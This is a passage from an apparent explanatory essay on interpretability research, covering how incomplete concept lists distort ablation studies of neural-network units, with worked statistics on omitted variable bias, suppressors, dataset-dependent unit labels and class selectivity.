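| Fire escapes (no photographs in the dataset) | No result |

An overall average can hide a severe loss in one class, as in the ski-resort experiment, or a gain. Removing one unit from Meyes and colleagues' network lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but improved recognition of one digit. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which units that responded selectively to one class seemed no more or less important than others when researchers measured overall accuracy. Selectivity was weakly related to importance when they measured the largest drop in any single class.

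The best-known demonstration of the problem uses a computer chip that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip so that they could check the results against the right answer. The chip was the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their wiring in enough detail for a simulation to run the original games.

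Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. Then they started each game, checked whether the chip drew the first frame, and counted the game as lost if it didn't.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
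| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and each game happens to need a different mix of these circuits before its first frame appears. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a few dozen *Donkey Kong* transistors whose job is to run that game. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game. They conclude that the experiment uncovers only a very superficial causal relationship, and that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same sum.

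The matching step worked no better on the chip. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. In a neuron, this would look like a clear preference, but they knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they singled out had no direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording were mainly concerned with transistors that seemed to matter to only one game, but the 1,565 whose removal had no effect are just as easy to misread. The test covered only startup. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Removing a transistor that the chip needs only when a player presses a button, or only for some other program, could therefore have no effect in any of the three games.

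Unlike a neural network, a chip is designed rather than trained, and it has far less redundancy than a brain. But its simplicity should have made the experiment easier to interpret. The mistake about *Donkey Kong* transistors comes from treating three games as a full account of what the chip does, not from noise, learning or an incomplete wiring diagram.

Researchers can avoid listing abilities by scoring every change in the output. Li and Janson compare the damaged model's predictions with those of the intact model, and Gong and colleagues measure the shift in the probabilities of all possible next words. Such measures can detect changes that nobody thought to name, but only on the inputs in the dataset. If the photographs included no staircases and the staircase unit stayed at 0 throughout, replacing its value with its mean or with its value on another photograph would change nothing, because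 both would also be 0.

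## How does a missing concept distort the result?

An incomplete concept inventory can bias an ablation study's conclusion even when researchers choose harmless replacement values, allow for backup units, and score every ability the network has. Most such studies compare units to test whether those that match the inventory well also matter most. The result depends partly on concepts that the units encode but the inventory omits.

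### Impact times imbalance

Give each unit two scores. Its score c measures how well it tracks concepts on the list, and its score u measures how well it tracks concepts that aren't on it. The researchers know c, but nobody has measured u. Suppose that removing a unit lowers the network's accuracy by

effect = βc + γu

percentage points. The researchers would like to know β, the cost of losing information about listed concepts. All they can do is plot the effects against c and fit a straight line. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis, so

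slope = cov(βc + γu, c) / var(c) = β + γ × cov(u, c) / var(c) = β + γδ.

Here δ is the slope of u on c, meaning how much higher u tends to be in units whose c is higher by 1. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, *omitted variable bias*.

Let β be 2 and γ be 3, and compare units that score 0 on the listed concepts with units that score 1.

| δ | Average u where c = 0 | Average u where c = 1 | Average effect where c = 0 | Average effect where c = 1 | Fitted slope |
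|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The true value is 2 in every row, but the study's estimates would range from 0.8 to 3.2. Either sign of δ is plausible. It would be negative if units specialise, so that a unit devoted to a listed concept encodes little about unlisted ones. It would be positive if some units carry more information than others, or if unlisted concepts tend to appear alongside listed ones. If δ fell below −2/3, the slope would become negative, which would suggest that units matching listed concepts matter less than other units.

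The slope in the middle row is unbiased, but that doesn't mean unmatched units are unimportant. Removing a unit that scores 0 on every listed concept still lowers performance by 0.9 points on average.

Testing more units won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The problem also isn't limited to fitting a straight line. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves more generally that when a model predicts an outcome from only some of the relevant variables, it absorbs whatever part of the missing variables' effect it can predict from the ones it has. In the paper's simulations with artificial images, the error remained as the training set grew.

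### How strong would the missing concept have to be?

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how large an unlisted concept's effect would have to be to explain a result. Suppose a study finds a slope of 3.2 and a critic suspects that an unlisted concept is responsible for all of it. Then γδ would have to be 3.2. If δ is at most 0.4, γ must be at least 8, which would be a large effect. Anyone who finds an effect that large implausible can still conclude that listed concepts matter, but can't rely on the exact slope.

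This is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*, which statisticians developed for studies where they can't run a randomised experiment. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance", which correspond to γ and δ. Their example is a survey from Darfur in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on an index of pro-peace attitudes that runs from 0 to 1. A critic might object that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and already had different attitudes. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, people there would have to score about 0.4 higher to explain the whole difference, which is hard to believe in small and fairly uniform villages.

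With an unknown concept, it is hard even to say what scale u should have, and doubling the scale halves γ and doubles δ. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the problem in terms of shares of variation, which have no units. Their *robustness value* is

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = t/√df.

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. Suppose a study fits a line to 402 units and gets a t of 4. Then f is 4/√400, or 0.2, and RV is about 0.18. An unlisted concept could reduce the slope to zero only if it accounted for at least 18% of either the variation in c or the variation in the ablation effects that c leaves unexplained.

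A t-statistic of 4 would convince most people that a result isn't due to chance, but it is little evidence that the result is robust to a missing variable. The Darfur result had a t-statistic of 4.2. An omitted variable that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in who was injured to eliminate the estimated effect.

Even if no missing concept matters more than "tree" does, an informal comparison with "tree" can misjudge the bias from leaving one out. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such comparisons can fail because omitting a variable also distorts the estimates for the variables that remain. In their simulated data, the true effect was zero and the omitted variable was exactly as strong as a measured one. The biased estimate was 0.5. By informal comparison with the measured variable, including the omitted one would reduce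 this to 0.31, but it would actually have reduced it to 0. A corrected comparison gave the right answer. Economists widely use related methods that compare measured with unmeasured variables, and *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) cites a series of papers on the limitations of the early ones.

The exercise is harder for ablation studies than for surveys, for two reasons. The critic of the Darfur study could name the village centre and argue about plausible numbers, but nobody can estimate the imbalance of a concept that nobody has thought of. Ablation studies also often report that something doesn't matter, and researchers seldom feel the need to defend a null result against hidden variables. The same formulas apply to null results, which are just as vulnerable, since researchers would find a slope of 0 if β were 2 and γδ were −2.

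### When unlabelled units are a mixture

Many studies skip the regression and compare labelled units with unlabelled ones. Suppose a layer has 100 units and the inventory provides labels for 40. Of the other 60, 30 encode a concept missing from the inventory and 30 encode nothing. Removing any unit that encodes something lowers accuracy by one point, and removing any other unit has no effect.

The labelled units have a mean loss of 1.0, and the unlabelled units have a mean loss of 30/60, or 0.5. Half of the unlabelled units matter exactly as much as the labelled ones, and the rest don't matter at all. The means could easily be misread as showing that each unlabelled unit matters half as much as a labelled one, which isn't true of any unit in the layer. A plot of the individual losses would show two separate clumps.

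The same network gives different results when the researchers change what they list or what they score:

| Study design | Labelled units | Their mean loss | Unlabelled units | Their mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, all abilities scored | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Original list, only listed abilities scored | 40 | 1.0 | 60 | 0 |
| List extended to cover 20 of the hidden 30 | 60 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.25 |
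| Complete list, all abilities scored | 70 | 1.0 | 30 | 0 |

Extending the list moves 20 useful units out of the unlabelled group, which leaves 10 useful units among 40. The gap between the groups widens from 0.5 to 0.75, although the network has not changed.

The second and fourth designs give the same pair of means, 1.0 and 0. In the fourth, the unlabelled units are useless. In the second, half of them are useful, but the outcome measure is a second inventory with the same gap as the first, so it doesn't detect their loss. A researcher could therefore see a clean separation between labelled and unlabelled units with either a perfect list or a poor one that determined both the labels and the scoring. A reader can't tell which from the means alone. In real networks, units also differ in importance and can compensate for each other's loss, but neither complication removes the ambiguity.

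### Needing a unit that doesn't encode the concept

So far, a useful unit has always encoded the thing it is useful for. It doesn't have to. Suppose a network must recover a signal s that is 1 if a photograph shows a staircase and −1 if it doesn't, with both equally likely. Two units are available:

h1 = s + n

h2 = n

The disturbance n might be the brightness of the scene. It is unrelated to s and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9, so its typical size is 3, three times that of the signal. The network computes h1 − h2, which equals s, so it is always right.

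The activations of h2 have the same distribution whether or not there is a staircase, so a probe that uses only h2 to detect staircases will be right half the time, no matter how flexible the probe is or how large the dataset. A study whose list of concepts includes "staircase" but not "brightness" will leave h2 unlabelled.

Setting h2 to zero leaves the network with only h1, so it predicts "staircase" whenever h1 is positive. If a photograph has a staircase and n is −4, then h1 is −3 and the prediction is wrong, whereas before the network would have computed −3 − (−4) = 1. With a staircase present, the network is right whenever n is above −1. This happens about 63% of the time, since n is normal with standard deviation 3, and by symmetry accuracy is the same without a staircase. Removing a unit with no information about staircases has therefore lowered accuracy at detecting them from 100%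 to 63%.

Zero is also the mean of h2, and no other constant would give higher accuracy, so a poor choice of replacement does not explain the distortion. Using the value of h2 from another random photograph would lower accuracy to about 59%, because it adds a second disturbance instead of removing the first.

Statisticians call a variable like h2 a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which the risk of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, however, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Lighting and weather can play the same role in photographs.

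People disagree about how much credit a suppressor deserves. In the two-unit example, h1 and h2 have weights of equal size, 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats it as a mistake to conclude that they contribute equally, because h2 contains none of the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also warns that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from variables that have a misleading association with the answer. This objection is reasonable if the goal is to find where the information about s comes from. But an ablation study tests whether the output depends on the unit, and here it does. The large effect of removing h2 is a correct result, and the only mistake would be to infer from it that h2 detects staircases.

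Neuroscientists have faced the same question about real neurons. They call a neuron *tuned* to a feature of a stimulus, such as its direction of motion, if its firing rate depends on that feature. In *Untuned but not irrelevant*, Zylberberg (2017) objects that earlier work ignored untuned neurons on the "tacit assumption that they are unimportant". Using calculations and recordings from the visual cortex of mice, Zylberberg showed that even neurons with no tuning at all, as opposed to tuning too weak to meet the experimenter's threshold, can improve the information in a population, provided their random fluctuations are correlated with those of tuned neurons. In some conditions, replacing tuned neurons with untuned ones makes the population more informative.

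Recordings from people show the effect in a memory task. Daume, Kamiński and colleagues (2024), in *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients held one or three pictures in mind, each from one of five categories. The firing of one group of hippocampal neurons followed the interplay of two brain rhythms but did not seem to depend on the pictures. A classifier that used only the neurons in this group with no category preference identified the category in 26% of cases, which was not reliably better than the 20% expected by chance. The figure was 73% for the neurons that did have a preference.

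However, when Daume and colleagues added single rhythm-following neurons to a classifier's input, the classifier became better at identifying the category a patient was remembering. They then shuffled the trials within each condition, which kept each neuron's own responses but broke the link between its fluctuations and its neighbours'. After that, adding the neurons no longer helped. We would expect this from the two-unit example, since h2 is useful only while its n is the same n that disturbs h1. Because the experiment removed neurons from a classifier and not from a brain, it shows that the information is available in the population, but not that the brain reads it this way.

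A neuron can also seem untuned because the probe measures the wrong aspect of its activity. In *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, Insanally, Albanna and colleagues (2024) trained simulated networks of spiking neurons to respond to one stimulus and ignore six others. They silenced the 60 output units whose firing rates changed least during the task, replacing the signals these units sent to the rest of the network with noise at the same average rate. This reduced the networks' performance by 1.58 on a standard measure of discrimination, whereas silencing the 60 most responsive units reduced it by 0.92. When 300 units were silenced, the reduction was 2.27 for the least responsive units and 2.61 for the most responsive.

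The spike timing of these unresponsive units carried information about the task, as *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* had already reported for neurons in rats. A better probe would have found this information. So the units weren't suppressors in the strict sense, or at least not only that. No probe for s will find anything in h2 alone, but a simple check on groups of units will. If h2 is useful, a classifier given both h1 and h2 predicts s better than one given only h1.

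### Correcting for what nobody measured

Researchers can sometimes remove part of the bias without measuring the hidden variables if they know something about how those variables behave. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studies *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. These models depend on a concept inventory in the same way ablation studies do, although they don't involve ablating units.

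Bahadori and Heckerman draw a causal diagram. In their main application, the species of a bird (y) determines its true characteristics, such as whether its back is green (d), and these help determine the photograph (x). An annotator records the characteristics, but the record (c) can differ from the truth because of hidden context (u), such as greenish light, which affects both the photograph and the annotator's judgement. The diagram also has a direct link between species and photograph, which represents everything in the photograph that helps identify the species but is missing from the list of concepts.

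The diagram separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The hidden context u is a *confounder*, which creates a false association between the photograph and the recorded concepts. A missing concept, such as the staircase in a scene classifier, is instead part of the direct link.

The correction deals with the confounder and borrows a technique from economics known as *instrumental variables*. It needs a variable that is related to the true concepts but not to the hidden context, and Bahadori and Heckerman use the species:

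1. Predict each recorded concept from the species alone. With distinct species, this amounts to taking the average record for each one.
2. Train a network to predict these averages, instead of the original records, from the photographs.
3. Predict the species from the output of the second step.

Averaging works because odd lighting in one picture isn't systematically related to the species, so it cancels out across many pictures. For example, surroundings and reflections in one photograph of a pelagic cormorant led the annotator to mark its back as definitely green, a score of 1. The average for the species was 0.12, and the corrected model gave this photograph 0.11.

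The method depends on the strong assumptions that the hidden context is independent of the species and that causes run from species to concepts to photograph, as in the diagram. The first assumption would fail if most photographs of cormorants were taken over green water, because the error would then be in the species average too. The first step also discards any real differences between birds of the same species, because it replaces every record with a species average.

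Bahadori and Heckerman tested the correction on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. The answers, concepts, hidden context and inputs were each lists of 100 numbers. The researchers mixed the hidden context into both the recorded concepts and the inputs, then measured how closely each method's concepts matched the true ones. With the ordinary method, the bias remained even as the amount of data grew. The correction brought the concepts closer to the true ones, but it approached perfect recovery only in a special case where the hidden context and the answers affected entirely separate directions in the data. In the general case, each input's 100 numbers blend 100 true concepts with 100 hidden influences, and no amount of data can fully separate them.

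These artificial data had no direct link between answers and inputs, so the test covers confounders but not missing concepts. The bird photographs, with 200 species and 312 concepts, are closer to a realistic case. With the correction, the right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. That is a substantial gain, although some of it may come from training the model on concept scores that are themselves computed from the species. After the correction, training an unrestricted network on whatever the concepts fail to predict measures how incomplete the list is but doesn't identify what is missing.

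### Different mistakes need different checks

The most obvious mistake is *false irrelevance*, which means judging a unit unused when the network needs it. An engineer who deleted all 60 unlabelled units from the 100-unit layer would lose 30 useful ones. Ablating each unit and testing a wide range of abilities would catch most such cases. Adding concepts to the list is less reliable. For example, adding "brightness" would give h2 a label, but someone looking for units that help detect staircases would still overlook it.

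A missing concept can also lead researchers to credit its effect to a listed concept that often occurs with it. Suppose the staircase unit from the earlier example is still active on 60 of 1,000 photographs, and the list now includes "banister" but not "staircase".

| Photographs | Number | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase with banister | 50 | 48 |
| Staircase without banister | 10 | 9 |
| Banister without staircase | 5 | 0 |
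| Neither | 935 | 3 |

The unit is active on 48 of the 55 photographs with banisters and on only 12 of the other 945, so it looks like a very good banister detector. Removing it damages the recognition of stairwells, and the study concludes that the network recognises stairwells by their banisters. The ablation can't reveal the mistake, because the damage is the same whatever the unit is called. Only the 15 photographs that show a staircase or a banister but not both can reveal it, and the unit's activity on them clearly fits staircases better. In the formula, even if banisters contributed nothing (β = 0), the fitted slope would still be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

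*Contaminated control groups* distort a result even when every label is correct. To separate the damage caused by losing a concept from the damage caused by any disturbance to the network, researchers often subtract the effect of removing other units. If they use the unlabelled units of the 100-unit layer as the control, they subtract 0.5 from 1.0 and report that losing a labelled unit's concept causes a loss of half a point, when it causes a loss of a whole one. Drawing the control units at random from the whole layer shrinks the reported effect further, to 0.3, because on average 70% of them encode something and the control loss is therefore 0.7. A random group can show whether the labelled units matter more than typical units do, but it can't replace a control group of units that encode nothing.

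## Does a different list of concepts change the verdict on a unit?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether units in one scene classifier kept their labels when the concept list changed, and about half of the labels they compared changed completely. An incomplete list does more harm to ablation studies when labels depend this much on the list used.

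### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the IoU procedure to label the units of ResNet18, a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They labelled the units twice, once with the probe dataset ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden. The two datasets differ in both their photographs and their lists of concepts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

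Of the 512 units in the layer studied, 123 scored above 0.04 for some concept with each of the two datasets. The other 389 therefore matched no concept with at least one dataset. Among the 123, the paper's main text counts 60 units whose two labels are very different, while the full list in its appendix marks 69. Whether two labels are very different is sometimes a matter of judgement. For example, the paper treats "runway" and "airplane" as similar.

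| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | IoU with ADE20k | IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

If two researchers each had one of these datasets and both removed unit 239, they would measure the same damage. But one would attribute it to the loss of a pool table detector and the other to the loss of a horse detector.

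Seven of the 123 units were labeled "pool table" with ADE20k, which is suspiciously many. With Pascal, the same seven were labeled as detectors of airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TVs. They may have little in common except that ADE20k lacks a better label for what each responds to.

A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could also get different labels from the two datasets without either label being wrong. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 units on how well its label from one dataset fit in the other. That score passed 0.04 for only seven units. Unit 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" in ADE20k and 0 for "pool table" in Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that units responding to several concepts don't explain the result.

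The check is weaker than it looks, because a score of 0 can mean that a dataset doesn't use that name. Nine of the 69 units got the label "bus" with Pascal, and all nine scored 0 for "bus" in ADE20k, where the label for a bus is "autobus". A concept can also be too rare in one dataset to reach the cutoff. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

Pascal's bedroom photographs also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each dataset represents the classifier's training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the classifier's final layer on each set of images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained classifier agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's. They recommend probe datasets that resemble the training data, which favours ADE20k here, though neither dataset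 is a close match.

Labels for whole layers depend on the dataset too. A linear classifier that predicts "ceiling" from all of a layer's activations has one weight per unit, and these weights form a direction called a *concept activation vector*. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors from the two datasets for 32 fairly common concepts and found an average similarity of about 0.09. This is only slightly better than chance, since the similarity between two random directions in 512 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04.

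Even so, the vectors predicted their concepts well. Given two images, only one of which contained the concept, they ranked that image higher about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. The layer evidently holds the information in both cases, but a classifier can read it out in many ways, and the dataset affects which one it learns.

A mismatched dataset can produce misleading labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) studied a network that identifies bird species. When they probed it with ADE20k, some units matched "pool table", with an IoU as high as 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither concept helps tell birds apart. The pool table score is eight times the usual cutoff, so a high score doesn't guarantee a sensible label. When 100 people rated how relevant such labels were to the network's task, the average was 1.51 out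 of 5, compared with 4.30 for labels from bird photographs and a list of bird concepts.

La Rosa and Gilpin also kept the photographs and the list the same but replaced the human outlines of the concepts with outlines from a segmentation model, which can mark anything a user names. The two sets of outlines led to mostly the same concepts for a scene classifier's weaker activations, but only 56% of the concepts were shared for the strongest band. Many of the differences were mild. For example, one unit changed from a "CD player" detector to a "video player" detector.

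### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Even a stable label can be misleading, because the network may be unable to recognise the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from a network's features, then scored them on precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the types of scene that researchers use those concepts to explain. The gap was wider for a popular dataset of birds, at 2.3% for concepts such as colours and shapes and 65.9% for species.

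"Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3%. One published method explains "bathroom" using five concepts that were all harder to learn, ranging from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first detecting screen doors. Some of the gap may be due to a shortage of labelled images for the rarer concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. This would remove some dubious labels, but it would also shorten the list and probably leave more units unlabelled. Shorter lists are also easier for people to use. Participants spotted 72% of the concepts present in a photograph when they had 8 to look for, but only 57% when they had 32. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep the list short when they want to describe a network to people, but they need a long one to sort units for an ablation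 study.

### Building new concepts from old ones

Researchers can extend an inventory without labelling anything new by combining the concepts already on it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas did this for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier:

1. Score every single concept against the unit and keep the best ten.
2. Join each of these to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
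3. Keep the best ten formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

The search for formulas is a *beam search*, which explores only the most promising formulas at each step. The average unit's best IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

Formulas that combine several concepts match unit 106 better than any single concept does. Its best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a formula of three concepts scored 0.12 and one of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula covers pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, volleyball and badminton, but excludes football fields. The unit evidently detects sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the closest single concept on the list.

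Formulas also separate units that share a label. When each label was a single concept, 15 units were labeled "pool table", more than for any other concept, and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. Allowing formulas of up to three concepts raised that share to 97%.

Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These concepts seem unrelated, but the images all contain vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no formula could name the concept, and a person had to recognise it. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 tracked a meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of the 88, the images shared a visual pattern but the words in the formula had no obvious connection. If their judgement is right, more than a fifth of the units they inspected tracked something that the list could describe only indirectly.

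They then asked whether the units they could explain best were good for the network. For each unit, they compared its IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. The correlation was 0.31, so the network tended to be more accurate when a well-explained unit was active.

The result was the opposite in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The inventory consisted of common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. The correlation was −0.60, so the model tended to be less accurate when better-explained units were active.

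Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the choice of concepts. People had labelled the photographs with things relevant to recognising scenes. But looking for particular words is not enough to judge whether one sentence implies another, so a unit that matches a simple rule about words is probably tracking a shortcut. One unit was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly predicted a contradiction.

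These correlations don't come from ablations, so they can't show what removing the units would do. But they are a reason to be cautious about general claims such as Bau and colleagues' conclusion that more interpretable units matter to more classes, because a list of shortcuts will pick out different "interpretable" units than a list of useful concepts would.

### Won't a longer list always find something?

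If a longer list of concepts gives more units a label, a sceptic may suspect that it would give any unit a label. This is true if formulas can be of any length, because the best possible IoU would then approach 1, as La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. Even with a limit of three concepts per formula, 1,198 concepts and three ways to join them give about 15 billion formulas.

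Joining weak matches with OR can lift a unit over the 0.04 cutoff. Take the earlier unit with 1,000 active pixels and three concepts that each cover 500 pixels without overlapping. If the unit shares 40 pixels with each concept, each has an IoU of 40/1,460, or 0.027, and fails. Joined with OR, the concepts share 120 pixels with the unit, for an IoU of 120/2,380, or 0.050, and the unit gets a label. A search through thousands of concepts will find the ones that happen to overlap most with the unit, so a cutoff set for single concepts is too lenient for formulas.

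La Rosa and colleagues found signs of this inflation in a scene classifier. Moving from single concepts to three-concept formulas raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's active region that the label covered rose only from 14% to 15%. They recommend reporting several measures, since IoU alone can make longer formulas look better than they are.

Part of a formula may also be untested. One unit's formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to describe a unit that ignores ball pits in dining rooms. La Rosa and Gilpin found that the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody knows how the unit would respond to one. They also developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length. Beam search had missed that formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the network, though the average gain in IoU for those units was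 tiny.

How much does a longer list increase the risk of a false match? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on the error. For a simple score, the accuracy with which a unit's activity predicts a concept, the margin of error is

margin = √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n).

Here C is the number of candidate concepts, n is the number of inputs in the probe dataset, and δ is the accepted risk that any candidate's measured score is off by more than the margin. With δ at 5%, the margins are:

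| Candidates | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 concept | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 concepts | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| 15 billion formulas | 0.117 | 0.037 |

Adding candidate concepts increases the margin of error, but slowly. A list of 1,000 concepts needs about three times as many inputs as a single concept for the same margin. IoU needs more inputs overall, because only those that activate the unit or contain the concept count towards the sample size. With 1,000 concepts and 100 such inputs, the margin is 0.23. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

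Another safeguard is a significance test. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) notes that small positive IoU scores may be random, and it gives each label a p-value by comparing the unit's activations on inputs with and without the concept. But the usual threshold of 0.05 is meant for a single test. If a unit encodes nothing and researchers test it against 1,000 concepts, about 50 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.00005. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies this correction when it looks for neurons that match concepts in models of tabular data.

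The most convincing check is to choose a label on one set of inputs and test it on another. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) did this with photographs from Google Images, using each label as a search term. The study held out some photographs while confirming the labels, then used them for a final test. The "crosswalk" unit was active on 43 of the 47 held-out photographs of crosswalks, and 19 of the 20 labels passed.

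The number of confirmed labels depends on where the labels come from. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) compared three sources and confirmed 19 labels from a method based on logical reasoning, 14 from the language model GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. With the logical method, *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units using a different dataset, SUN2012, compared with 19 using ADE20k. The study also changed the network, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference.

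A label can be too easy to confirm. In the 2026 study, a label was confirmed only if its unit was active on at least 80% of the photographs found with that label. The "snowy mountain" unit was active on 95% of its photographs, but also on 53% of those found with other labels. A fair test has to check how often the unit is active on both sets.

Testing a label on new inputs can show that it matched by chance, but may not show that the right concept is missing from the list. The unit that detects vertical rails would probably respond to new pictures of fire escapes too, so the label "fire escape" would pass. Repeating the matching on randomly redrawn data has the same weakness. Yan and colleagues redraw the probe dataset 100 times and collect the labels that a unit receives, which gives a set of candidates with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. But the guarantee assumes that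 the right concept is on the list. If it isn't, the same wrong label may come up every time.

Someone therefore has to look at what activates the unit and suggest new concepts. In their study of outlines, La Rosa and Gilpin noticed one unit that seemed to respond to shop windows, although its label combined terms such as "trade name" and "brand name", with an IoU of 0.093. ADE20k had no label for shop windows. They added the missing concepts, had the segmentation model outline them, and got a label with a higher IoU. The search would have ignored the new concepts if they had fitted worse than the old ones. But La Rosa and Gilpin chose these concepts by looking at the unit's activations, so the higher score should be confirmed on photographs they did not use to make that choice.

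## What happened when researchers removed units that no class or concept explained?

The classes an image classifier learns to tell apart serve as a ready-made concept inventory. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups used these classes to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. Their results seemed to conflict, partly because the groups measured different kinds of damage.

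### Class selectivity and overall damage

The dispute began with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They gave each unit a score for *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that responds only to buses scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

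Morcos and colleagues tested three kinds of network. One read handwritten digits, one sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and one sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

Selectivity and damage did not have the strong positive correlation expected if selective units mattered most. In the digit networks, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others.

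Replacing unit activations with zero doesn't seem to have exaggerated the damage. When Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of units from CIFAR-10 networks, setting activations to their means did more harm than setting them to zero.

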